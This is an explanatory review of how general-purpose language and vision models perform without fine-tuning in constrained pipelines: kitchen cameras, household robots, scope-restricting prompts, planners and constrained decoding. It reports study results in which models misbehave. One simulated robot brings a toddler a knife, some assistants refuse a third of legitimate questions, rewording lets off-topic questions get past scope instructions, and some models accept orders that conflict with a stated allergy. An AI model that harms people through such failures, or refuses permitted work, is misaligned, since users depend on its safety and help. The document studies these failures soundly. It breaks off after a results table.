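# Reliability of general-purpose language and vision models used without fine-tuning in task-restricted pipelines

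## General-purpose models and the pipelines built around them

A general-purpose model is a language or vision-language model that its maker has trained for many tasks and that others use as shipped. Builders often give such a model one narrow job, such as tagging pictures for a catalogue or monitoring a warehouse aisle for spills, without training it further. They restrict it through the surrounding software, using fixed questions, fixed answer formats, checks on its output, stored records, and rules about when to act. The pipeline's reliability then depends on both the model and that software, and their contributions are easy to confuse.

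### What the models take in and produce

A language model splits input text into short pieces called tokens, computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Answering questions doesn't change the weights, so the model retains none of its answers unless another program stores them.

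A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images or video together with text, and answers in text. It divides each image into patches and converts them into a form that the language model can process alongside the words. The model usually receives video as a series of stills, often small ones. *OpenHome* (Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on clips from household cameras, using one frame per second and shrinking each to about 596 by 335 pixels, although most of the clips had at least 1080p resolution. Small objects, such as a bunch of keys on a far worktop, cover very few pixels at that size.

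A plain description of a scene is of limited use to another program. *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (Pätzold, Nogga and Behnke, 2025), which builds robot vision from unmodified models, identifies three obstacles. A VLM takes longer to describe a scene than a conventional vision system takes to process it. The description is free prose, which software cannot readily parse, and it does not tie statements to particular parts of the image. Much of the software built around a VLM deals with these obstacles.

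Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training for a particular task, while a new prompt changes only the input. The *Xiaomi MiMo-VL-Miloco Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model for homes. Xiaomi further trained a VLM with seven billion weights on curated material from home environments, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers during training.

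### Why builders leave the weights alone

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run systems built on language models for real users (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Fourteen used the models as shipped, but three of the four teams with firm limits on response time had adjusted the weights. Two teams said the models already met their needs. Teams also said that fine-tuning takes substantial effort to set up and has to be repeated when the underlying model changes. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional contacts and towards the Americas, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as estimates of how common each practice is. The teams' reasons are therefore probably more useful than the percentages.

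Fine-tuning needs labeled examples, which don't exist for many tasks. In *CAPSTONE*, Hossain, Ridoy and colleagues (2025) pass the output of ready-made vision software as text to an unmodified language model. They say they avoided training because of the large datasets, computing power and expense it requires. The shortage of examples is worst for dangerous events. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, so training covers the most critical cases thinly. For example, a household that wanted to train a model to detect pans forgotten over a flame would first need footage of many such incidents.

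Tasks also change, and adding a question to a prompt takes a minute, whereas adding a category to a fine-tuned model may require new data and another training run. In the robot system of Pätzold and colleagues, a user can redefine before each update which object attributes the VLM should extract.

Builders often have no access to a model's weights. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models, which customers reach over the internet and can fine-tune only if the maker sells that as a service. Such services have become less available. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, as of April 2026 that interface had offered no model for fine-tuning since May 2025, although Google's Vertex AI platform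 still did. A builder can instead download an open-weight model, but it will be less accurate. On the four-option questions of *OpenHome*, in October 2026, the best open-weight model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, scored 57.9% before any fine-tuning, 23 points below the 81.2% scored by Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

A model used without fine-tuning is also easier to replace when its provider retires it. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and when a base model is shut down, its fine-tuned versions disappear with it. In the image-tagging pipeline of Microsoft's *Teaching a Vision Model to See Like a Human Annotator* (2026), switching model providers is a configuration change. But Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests come to fit the behavior of one model, and that some teams keep old models running beside new ones because an upgrade can break a working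 system. After a switch, a team can keep its questions and rules but has to measure the error rates again.

### Pipelines, soft constraints and hard constraints

A pipeline performs one task through a fixed sequence of steps, or stages, some done by models and some by ordinary code. Each stage has its own input, output and error rate. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed set their sequence of steps in advance. One team's pipeline, which automates insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but cannot change the order.

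A soft constraint is a restriction that the builder asks the model to follow, such as an instruction in a prompt, and that the model can break. A hard constraint is one that code outside the model enforces, so the model cannot break it. Microsoft uses the same two terms for its prompts and its checking code. For example, Pätzold and colleagues need answers in JSON, a text format that programs can parse, and they request it by describing the expected structure in the prompt. This constraint is soft, and models sometimes wrap stray text around the JSON, which code then has to remove. Constrained decoding would make the constraint hard by blocking every next token that would violate the format, which guarantees a valid result. Pätzold and colleagues found the soft constraint good enough for their purposes.

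Kim and colleagues argue that training a model to behave safely imposes only a soft constraint because, however much it improves typical behaviour, it cannot block a bad decision from being carried out at run time. Only a mechanism outside the model can do that. This is a structural argument, not an experimental result, but it needs few assumptions and applies to a household camera as well as to a robot arm.

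A single rule often combines both kinds of constraint. Home Assistant's *AI Task* documents a home-automation feature that sends a single job to a model and gets a result back. The feature gives the model no means of controlling devices, which is a hard constraint. In one example, a doorbell rings, the model estimates the probability that the visitor is delivering a package, and code plays a thank-you message only if the figure is at least 0.9. The code always enforces this threshold, but the figure comes from the model, and the documentation warns that it is an estimate and "not a guarantee".

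### One frame through a kitchen camera

Pipelines of this type are in everyday use. In another of the Home Assistant examples, a pipeline photographs a goose coop every five minutes, prompts a model to count the birds inside, and stores the answer as a number. In NVIDIA's *Alerting Service*, a general-purpose VLM without task-specific fine-tuning generates the warehouse alerts. Users of Google's Home app can search their camera footage with questions like "Did the kids leave their bikes in the driveway?" and get back the matching clips.

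An invented system of the same sort uses a kitchen camera with the hob, worktop and table in view. Its jobs are to warn the household if someone leaves a pan on a lit hob and to answer the question "where are my keys?" At 18:42:10 on a Tuesday, a gas burner is alight under a pan, the keys are beside the kettle, and the room is empty.

Code first samples the video, taking one frame every ten seconds, shrinking it and attaching the time. Later stages have no record of what happened between frames, for example between 18:42:00 and 18:42:10.

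Code then sends the frame to a VLM with the same four questions it uses for every frame: whether a burner is lit, whether there is a pan on it, whether anyone is in the room, and whether the keys, glasses and phone are visible and, if so, where. The prompt allows "yes", "no" or "unclear" for the first three questions and a short list of places for the last. For this frame the model returns yes, yes, no, and "keys: beside the kettle", and marks the glasses and phone as not visible.

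The answer then goes to a verifier, which is any rule, program or second model that checks an output before the pipeline uses it. Here the verifier is a few lines of code that confirm that every question has an answer and that each answer is on the list for its question. If the model had answered that the keys were "somewhere near the window", which is not on the list, the code would have discarded the frame.

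The storage stage keeps one line per object. It replaces "keys: on the table, 17:55:40" with "keys: beside the kettle, 18:42:10". The line for the glasses stays the same because the frame shows no new location for them.

A warning rule, again in ordinary code, counts consecutive frames that show a lit burner, a pan on it and no person. After thirty such frames, or about five minutes, it sends an alert to the household's phones. Any other combination resets the count to zero. The 18:42:10 frame is the ninth in a row, so the rule does not send an alert yet. The system is not connected to the gas valve, so no answer from the VLM could open or close it.

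The last stage runs only on request. If someone types "where are my keys?" a few seconds later, code fetches the stored line and passes it, along with the question, to a language model, which writes the reply "Beside the kettle."

### Three failures

On another evening the hob is bare and unlit, but the VLM reports a pan over a flame. Both answers are on the list, so the verifier accepts them. An output in the right format with false content is a semantic error, and a reported object that is not in the image is a hallucinated object. If the same error recurs for five minutes in an empty room, the household gets an alert about a pan that does not exist. Android Authority relayed a user's similar complaint that Home Brief, Google's written recap of home camera recordings, had described people in a house where nobody had been for 24 hours. The complaint shows that the error occurs in a product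 on sale, but not how often.

On a third evening, the burner stays lit under a pan for forty minutes and no alert arrives. This is a missed event, meaning that the system did not report something relevant in its view in time. The VLM may have mistaken the pale blue flame for a reflection in every frame, or it may have answered correctly for nearly all of them. Even a model that is right on 29 of every 30 frames could prevent an alert all night if its wrong "no" answers were evenly spaced, because the count would never reach thirty.

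The system fails differently with the keys. At 08:10 they lie beside the kettle, the VLM correctly reports this, and code stores it. Ten minutes later someone carries them into the hall, where there is no camera. Later frames show no keys, but a newspaper could be covering them, so the stored line stays. At 19:00 the system answers "Beside the kettle." The record is a stale memory, one that the pipeline still uses although it is no longer true. In this case the VLM made no mistake, and every stage did what its builder specified.

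### Precision and recall

Precision and recall describe how often such a system goes wrong. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it reports. Suppose the household leaves a pan on a lit hob ten times in one month, and the system sends twelve warnings, eight of which correspond to real cases.

- Precision = correct warnings / all warnings = 8/12, or 67%. Four warnings were false alarms.
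- Recall = correct warnings / all real cases = 8/10, or 80%. Two pans went unreported.

Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. If the builder makes the rule wait ten minutes instead of five, the system might send seven warnings, six of them correct. Precision would rise to 86% and recall would fall to 60%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and most households would accept several false alarms to avoid one fire.

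Simple accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides this. At one frame every ten seconds, a 30-day month has 259,200 frames, and if the ten incidents last ten minutes each, they fill 600 of them. A program that always answered "no pan on a lit hob" would be right on 99.8% of frames but have a recall of zero.

Current models make enough mistakes for the distinction between model and pipeline to matter. In *OpenHome*, Gemini 4 Argon, the best of 32 models, correctly answered 66.1% of the counting questions and 65.7% of those about the order of events, where guessing would give 25%. Those scores do not carry over directly to a kitchen, because fewer than one question in ten involved an indoor camera and Wang and colleagues ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting. A builder who uses a model without fine-tuning cannot train such errors away and can only change the rest of the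 pipeline. The builder therefore needs to know which properties the rest of the pipeline can guarantee and which still depend on the model.

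## How errors add up along a chain of models

When each stage of a pipeline works on the output of the previous stage, one mistake can ruin the final result. *OK-Robot* (2024), by Liu, Orru and colleagues, is a useful historical case because the researchers recorded the point at which each attempt failed. It describes a household robot that takes requests of the form "pick up A and drop it on B" in homes it has never been in. The researchers trained nothing for it, but joined existing models with ordinary code and ran them on a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled base with one arm and a two-fingered gripper.

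### A robot assembled from ready-made models

Before the robot starts, a person films the room with an iPhone that records depth as well as color, which takes less than a minute. An object detector searches every frame for items on a long list of household objects, and a second model outlines each detected object. A third model, CLIP, converts pictures and words into vectors, which are lists of numbers that code can compare. CLIP gives each object a vector representing what it looks like. Code then builds a map of the room out of 5 cm cubes, each with a position and a vector.

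When the user asks for an object, CLIP turns the words into a vector too, and code finds the cube that matches it best. The robot drives to a point within arm's reach of that cube, leaving room to move the gripper, and takes a new picture with its head camera. A grasping model called AnyGrasp proposes grips for anything in view. Another model outlines the requested object, and code discards the grips outside the outline and favors horizontal ones among the rest. After lifting the object, the robot finds the destination by the same kind of search and opens the gripper slightly above it. The robot doesn't check whether each step worked before starting the next.

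Liu and colleagues' robot succeeded in 58.5% of 171 attempts in ten New York homes left as they were. It completed 14 of 17 attempts in one home but only 5 of 17 in another. The researchers then ran two more rounds in each home, clearing clutter, moving objects to places the arm could reach, and leaving out objects that were ambiguous or unsuitable, such as very large, translucent or slippery ones. The success rate rose to 82.4% in the last round, partly because the rooms were tidier and partly because the objects were easier, though that round had only about half as many attempts as the first.

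The most common cause of failure was retrieving the wrong object from the map (9.3% of attempts), followed by difficult grasp poses (8.0%) and hardware problems (7.5%). These percentages pool all three rounds, including the tidied ones, so they are not a breakdown of the 41.5% of attempts that failed in the untouched homes. The hardware problems, most of which a better vision model would not have fixed, included a 1 kg limit on what the extended arm could lift, small wheels that moved poorly between carpet and floor, and a camera that drifted out of calibration.

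Retrieval often depended on small differences in wording. The query "green zandu balm" failed, but "green zandu balm container" worked. The robot could not find an "orange soda can" until it was described as a "metallic golden beverage can", and "grey eye glass box" failed where "grey eyeglass box" worked. The search returns the closest match however poor it is, so a bad query sends the robot to the wrong place instead of producing an error. Liu and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't measure how often wording matters. Most such failures occurred where several similar objects were present, and the researchers suggest asking the user to confirm the object before the robot moves.

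### The product rule and retries

Suppose that the stages of a pipeline are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then the product of the individual chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A chain of three stages that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). A chain of ten stages at 95% each succeeds 60% of the time. To reach 90% overall, three equally reliable stages must each succeed about 96.5% of the time.

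OK-Robot's results in the untouched homes fit the same form. Navigation failed in 15% of all attempts and manipulation in 25%. So 85% of attempts reached the grasping stage, about 71% of those got the object into the gripper, and about 98% of those put it in the right place. Multiplying the three rates gives 59%, which matches the reported success rate apart from rounding. This calculation doesn't require the stages to be independent, because each rate counts only the attempts that reached that stage. A builder who tests each stage separately and multiplies the results to predict the whole pipeline's success rate does assume independence.

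A retry can recover much of the loss. Let p be the chance that a stage succeeds on any one try, and d the chance that the pipeline notices a failure. A stage with one retry succeeds either the first time, or after a failure that the pipeline notices:

p + (1 − p) × d × p

If a stage with a success rate of p = 0.8 detects every failure and retries once, its success rate rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and a chain of three such stages succeeds 88% of the time. If it detects only half of its failures, its success rate rises to 0.88, and a chain of three succeeds 68% of the time.

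| Success of each stage | Three stages, no retry | One retry, half of failures noticed | One retry, all failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 68% | 88% |
| 90% | 73% | 84% | 97% |
| 95% | 86% | 92% | 99% |

Three stages that are each 80% accurate and catch all their failures do slightly better than three that are each 95% accurate and catch none. A builder who cannot change the model's weights may therefore find it easier to improve error detection than accuracy.

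The formula assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often too optimistic. Given the same words and the same map, OK-Robot's search would return the same cube every time, so only a reworded request could help. Some failures, such as dropping a glass, make a second try impossible. Retrying also requires a verifier to detect failures, and the verifier can miss errors or reject correct outputs.

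### When stages are not independent

Clutter and poor light can affect several stages at once. Suppose that half of all homes are easy, with every stage succeeding 95% of the time, and half are hard, with every stage succeeding 65% of the time. Each stage still averages 80%, but the three-stage chain succeeds 57% of the time, instead of the 51% found by multiplying the averages. Because the chain succeeds 86% of the time in easy homes and 27% in hard ones, a builder who only multiplied the averages would slightly underestimate overall success and miss how often the system fails in hard homes. Retries also help less than expected, because the second try happens under the same conditions. If every failure is noticed and each failed stage is retried once, the chain succeeds 83% of the time, rather than the 88% expected if all homes were equally difficult.

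The product rule overestimates a chain's reliability when an early error makes a later stage's task harder. For example, a grasping stage might succeed 80% of the time when tested on perfect outlines, but less often in use, when an outline might include part of a neighboring bottle.

Later stages can also make up for errors in earlier ones. OK-Robot takes a new picture when it reaches the mapped location, so the map only has to be roughly right. The robot can still find a cup that has shifted a little since the scan, but not one that someone has moved to another room. Only running the whole chain shows the combined effect, though tests of single stages are still needed to explain it.

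### Finding the stage at fault

Suppose the kitchen system from the earlier example answers "Beside the kettle" when the keys have been on the table, in plain view, for an hour. Someone with a log of only that reply could not tell whether the VLM misread a frame or the storage step failed. If the pipeline also logs each frame, the VLM's raw answer, the verifier's decision and the stored line, a person can check them in order and find the earliest mistake.

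A later stage may have compensated for the earliest mistake, so that mistake did not necessarily cause the failure. A stronger test is to replace one stage's output with the correct answer and rerun everything after it. If the final answer becomes correct, the error at that stage was a cause of the failure. Doing this for one stage across a whole test set also shows how much the pipeline could gain from a better version of that stage. In the chain of three stages that are each 80% accurate, making one perfect raises the total accuracy from 51% to only 64%.

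Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, automated this test for agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. They divided each agent into perception, memory, planning and decision (choosing the next movement). As correct answers, they used a near-optimal route from a program with access to the full map and an image-labeling model's list of what was in view. Wherever an agent's output differed from the correct answer, their system, CanTest, substituted the correct one and let the agent finish the run. If this turned a failure into a success, the error counted as a cause, and CanTest attributed the failure to the earliest such error.

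Across three agents, correcting the part that CanTest had identified as the cause repaired 81–84% of memory failures, 84–86% of perception failures, 86–90% of planning failures and 95–97% of decision failures. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that their correct answers are accurate, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because CanTest had used the same answers to identify the cause. CanTest also found similar numbers of failures in all four parts, but it steers its search away from parts that have already produced many failures, so the counts don't show which part is weakest.

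Replacing one output at a time can also miss the causes of a failure. If an agent mistakes one door for another but would have failed later anyway because of a wrong turn, the run still fails when only one of the errors is corrected, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Outside a simulator, someone also has to supply the correct answers. For the kitchen camera, a person could do that for a sample of failures, but not for all 8,640 frames a day.

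Many builders simply read through failed runs and sort them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Co-Pilot*, did this for a smart-glasses assistant in which a language model chooses among tools such as a calendar or a chess engine. They had fine-tuned its video model on kitchen and everyday footage, so the system is not a pure case of models used as shipped. Most failures fell into four groups:

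- perception errors, such as a misread game board or an object located in the wrong place
- misunderstood requests, where the language model chose the wrong tool or misjudged what "this" referred to
- tool faults, such as a missing argument or an unexpected reply from an outside service
- memory errors, where the compressed history left out a relevant event

The most common failures were perception errors and misunderstood requests, especially in poor light or when the wearer's head moved quickly. Yang and colleagues give no counts, so the categories are useful as a checklist but not for deciding how to divide a budget.

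The assistant's success varied widely with the task. It completed 98.5% of simple jobs such as lookups and reminders, and gave sound advice in 98% of 50 board games. On Egolife, a set of questions about long first-person recordings, it answered only 40.9% correctly. In the board games, the pipeline determines the position by majority vote over several frames, then passes it to a conventional game engine. The voting filters out many single-frame mistakes, and the engine calculates moves without using a language model. Neither method is available for questions about long recordings, where the models have to find the right moment, summarize it without losing the relevant detail, and interpret it correctly.

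### General-purpose models controlling robots in 2026

Current general-purpose models can take over much more of the chain than OK-Robot's components could. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test in which language models wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and then attempted ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Because every scene was new, these figures don't show how reliably a model would repeat a success in the same scene.

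Success varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and Astra also succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes on the other six. Across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Artificial Analysis also awards partial credit, which brings Astra's score to 71.0 out of 100. Its 39 failed episodes therefore averaged about 26 points, which suggests that many broke down well before the last step.

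Other tests from 2026 suggest likely causes, although none of them examined these episodes. One likely cause is that objects that bend or need careful contact are hard to handle. A Chinese news report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), covers trials by the robotics company XDOF with real two-armed robots, on 16 tasks with 30 attempts each. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts. According to the report, models built specifically for robots also do much worse with soft objects, tools and complex contact than with simple grasping, so the laundry result is probably due as much to the difficulty of the task as to a weakness of general-purpose models.

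The number of steps left to the model also matters. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes an experiment that replaced ready-made commands, such as one for grasping and lifting an object, with the image processing, depth processing, grasp planning and joint calculations behind them. Success fell sharply, as the product rule would predict, because one dependable step had become several that the model could get wrong. Anthropic similarly reported in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

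Models also need to know what their last action did. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* (October 2026) reports that RoboColiseum, a simulated robot benchmark, tested this by removing one source of information at a time. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. In another test, the full system put a block into a box in all four layouts, but without a record of its earlier actions it succeeded in only two. In both logged failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement. Four layouts are too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

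Misreading the scene is another cause. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both through written descriptions and with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written versions. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this is not the rate to expect in everyday use. The comparison resembles the replacement test because the written version supplies a correct description of the scene. But the written version also removes the need to move a robot, so the comparison cannot show that perception caused every failure. It does suggest that the models' judgment about knives and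 toddlers was not the main problem.

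## Restricting what the model is asked and what it may answer

The weakest way to restrict a model to one task is to tell it what the task is. A developer can also control what information the model receives, assign part of the task to other software, or block any output that doesn't fit a fixed format. Each of these restrictions is harder to break than the one before, but even a fixed format only constrains the form of an answer, so the answer can still be wrong.

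### Instructions to stay on task

Builders usually set a model's scope in a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before anything the user types. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt described the assistant's role, what it should and should not answer, and a fallback reply for everything else, with examples. They then sent each assistant 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 unrelated exam questions.

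| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

Both columns matter, because a model can score well on refusals by refusing too much. GPT-4o mini refused almost every off-topic question, but also a third of the questions it should have answered. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so the individual scores are out of date, but they still show how much models can differ. Nearly the same instructions confined some models almost completely and had hardly any effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most models also refused less often when the researchers reworded off-topic questions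 to look relevant.

Adding a line after each question that tells the model to go back to its system prompt can help. When Lei and colleagues did this, Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate for off-topic questions rose from 69.7% to 98.4%, and it still accepted 98.3% of in-scope questions. But the same line cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of in-scope questions from 96.7% to 56.6%, so builders can't assume that wording that works on one model will work on another.

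Prompts did even less for two very small models. In *Scoping LLMs* (2025), Delcourt, Baek and colleagues tried to restrict versions of Llama 3.2 with one and three billion parameters to science and mathematics. They tested a direct instruction and a two-step method in which the model first classified the question, then answered or refused. These prompts either changed little or lowered accuracy on every subject.

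A separate classifier worked much better. It took as input the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a question, and code returned a refusal whenever the classifier labeled the question off-topic. Accuracy on off-topic questions fell to 5% or less, as intended. Accuracy on science and mathematics also fell, by 6.5% for the larger model and 18% for the smaller one, because the classifier blocked some legitimate questions. The refusal is a hard constraint, but it still depends on the classifier's statistical estimate. The method also requires access to the activations, which providers of closed models don't normally give.

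The kitchen camera avoids most of this problem because code sends the VLM the same four questions with every frame, and nobody can ask it anything else. Only the stage that answers typed questions could receive an unrelated question, such as one about homework. Replacing the text box with a menu of objects to look for would prevent that.

### Replacing the image with a description

A builder can also limit the model's input. CAPSTONE, a system by Hossain and colleagues, gives a language model a written report about an image instead of the image itself. An object detector searches overlapping tiles of the picture, and other ready-made programs estimate depth, read visible text, and identify colors and people's poses. Code turns the results into the report, which lists each object with its position, colors and the detector's confidence. The language model then answers a question using only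 this report.

On POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in a picture, CAPSTONE with the language model Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.9% to 87.5% of questions correctly, depending on the difficulty level. These scores are at most 1.1 points above the best VLM score at each level in the comparison, which Hossain and colleagues took from earlier publications. With Llama-3.2-1B, the system scored only 53% to 56%, where guessing would give about 50%, so a good description of the picture isn't enough if the language model can't reason from it.

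Because the description is readable, the researchers could trace mistakes. In a sample of 100 POPE questions, the system got ten wrong. The vision software caused six of the errors, typically by missing an object. The language model caused three by drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct description, and both contributed to the tenth. In one case the description listed a plate but no sandwich, and the model answered that there was a sandwich. In another it listed two people standing, and the model answered that there was nobody.

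CAPSTONE did much worse on a test of spatial relations, which asks whether a statement about where things are is true. Its accuracy was 55.2%, although its recall was 89.5%. The error analysis by Hossain and colleagues suggests that the recall was high because the model usually answered "yes", though they present it as a strength. In a sample of 300 statements, the model answered "yes" to 87.3%, but only 53.3% were true. Always answering "yes" would have given a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 53.3% on that sample, while CAPSTONE's reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 57%.

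Telling the model to reason step by step raised its recall from 52.7% to 89.5% but its accuracy by less than two points, so the instruction mostly made the model answer "yes" more often. In another comparison, removing the depth estimates from the report raised accuracy from 50.7% to 57.3%, probably because the estimates were unreliable.

Withholding the image prevents the language model from using details that the report leaves out. This helps protect privacy and makes errors easier to trace, but it also means the model cannot recover objects that the detector misses, such as the keys on the worktop.

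### Leaving the planning to a solver

Some tasks, such as restacking blocks into a new order, require a long sequence of steps. A builder can have the model describe the problem in a formal language and let conventional software find the solution, instead of having the model produce the whole sequence. The usual choice is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which specifies the relevant properties of the world and how actions change them (*ViPlan*, 2025).

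A PDDL task has two parts. The domain file defines the types of object, the statements that can be true of them, and the available actions, each with its preconditions and effects. For example, a robot may pick up a block from the table only if the block has nothing on top of it. The problem file lists the objects present, the statements true at the start, and the goal. A program called a planner then searches for a series of permitted actions that leads from the start to the goal.

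He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, gave two VLMs, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B, the domain file, an instruction and images of the scene. The VLM wrote the problem file, and the planner Fast Downward used both files to find a plan. The tests included 102 arrangements of real blocks, each photographed from four angles and needing 12 steps on average to solve, and 150 household tasks in a simulator. All five versions of this method did better than having the same VLMs write the plan directly.

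The researchers checked whether the planner could read each problem file, whether it found a plan, and whether that plan would reach the goal in the actual scene. Every file passed the first check. This is a clear improvement on the text-only tests in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), where weaker models often made syntax errors. All models in those tests also made semantic errors, and such errors still occur.

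In every version, the VLMs left out true statements more often than they added false ones, so recall was lower than precision. This held for objects, starting conditions and goals. In a typical error, the VLM stated that a block was on the table or that nothing was on top of it, but not both. The planner needs both facts before it can move the block.

That kind of omission tends to leave the planner without a solution, which at least shows that something went wrong. Other errors give no such sign. If the VLM leaves out part of the goal, the planner can return an incomplete plan, and if the VLM invents a block, the plan may depend on something that isn't there. The plan is guaranteed to be correct only for the scene described in the problem file, which may differ from the real scene.

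He et al. tried to reduce omissions by having code list every possible statement about the objects and asking the VLM to mark each one true or false. This gave no advantage over simpler versions, even when the VLM judged the statements one at a time. Describing the scene in words first helped Qwen3-VL, but GPT-5.2 did as well or better when it wrote the problem file directly. *ViPlan* tests a narrower role, in which the VLM only judges whether the planner's true-or-false statements hold in the image. In this role the VLM no longer makes planning errors, but it still makes perception errors.

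### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding restricts the output while the model is writing it. The builder supplies a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and values that an answer may contain. For the kitchen camera, the schema might require a field called "pan" with the value "yes", "no" or "unclear". Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, compares two programs that enforce such schemas, Outlines and XGrammar. They differ in detail, but the basic procedure is the same:

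1. Code converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what text can come next at each point.
2. It keeps track of the grammar's state, meaning how far the output has progressed. At the start, only an opening brace may be permitted. After the field name "pan", only the three values are.
3. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, as usual.
4. Code sets the probability of every token that the state doesn't permit to zero. This is called masking.
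5. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. This is called renormalizing.
6. It selects a token, updates the state and repeats the process until the grammar permits the output to end.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens, then the new probability of a permitted token is

q(t) = p(t) / Z

and the new probability of any other token is zero.

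Suppose the VLM is about to answer whether there is a pan on the burner, and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next:

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| yes | 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 |
| no | 0.15 | Yes | 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 |

The constrained answer is now more likely to be "yes". But suppose that 90% of the answers beginning with "The" would have continued with something like "The burner is bare, so no". Without the mask, the model would have answered "no" 69% of the time (0.15 + 0.60 × 0.90). The mask excluded most of the "no" answers because they began with "The", and renormalizing then favored "yes".

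The example shows two ways a format can make answers worse. Masking acts on one token at a time, regardless of how a blocked sentence would have continued. A short format also leaves no room for intermediate steps, such as noting that the burner is bare before answering. Since a model computes each token from the text so far, removing those steps can change the answer.

The method adds little delay with the right software. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and barely slowed the models down. Outlines took a few seconds on average, and 19.5 seconds for the most complex schema.

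### Valid orders for the wrong food

Restaurant ordering is a good test of how much a valid output format helps, because a correct order has an exact form and a wrong one can harm someone. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) introduces OrderBench, a test based on a seven-item menu with sizes, permitted changes, allergens and dietary labels. It has 300 customer requests, 30 in each of ten categories. Some are simple orders, while others remove an ingredient, change only one of two dishes, ask for something that isn't on the menu, or include a dish that conflicts with a stated allergy. The model has to return a structured order and mark it as accepted, in need of clarification, or rejected for safety.

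Li ran every request through four open-weight models in two modes. In the first, a soft constraint, the prompt included the schema and asked the model to follow it. The second used the same prompt, but the provider also enforced the schema. An answer counted as a semantic success only if its status, items, quantities, changes and stated dietary needs were all exactly right. It counted as an unsafe acceptance if the model accepted an order that conflicted with an allergy or diet, or that included something the restaurant didn't offer.

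| Model | Mode | Valid format | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prompt only | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Enforced schema | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Prompt only | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Enforced schema | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
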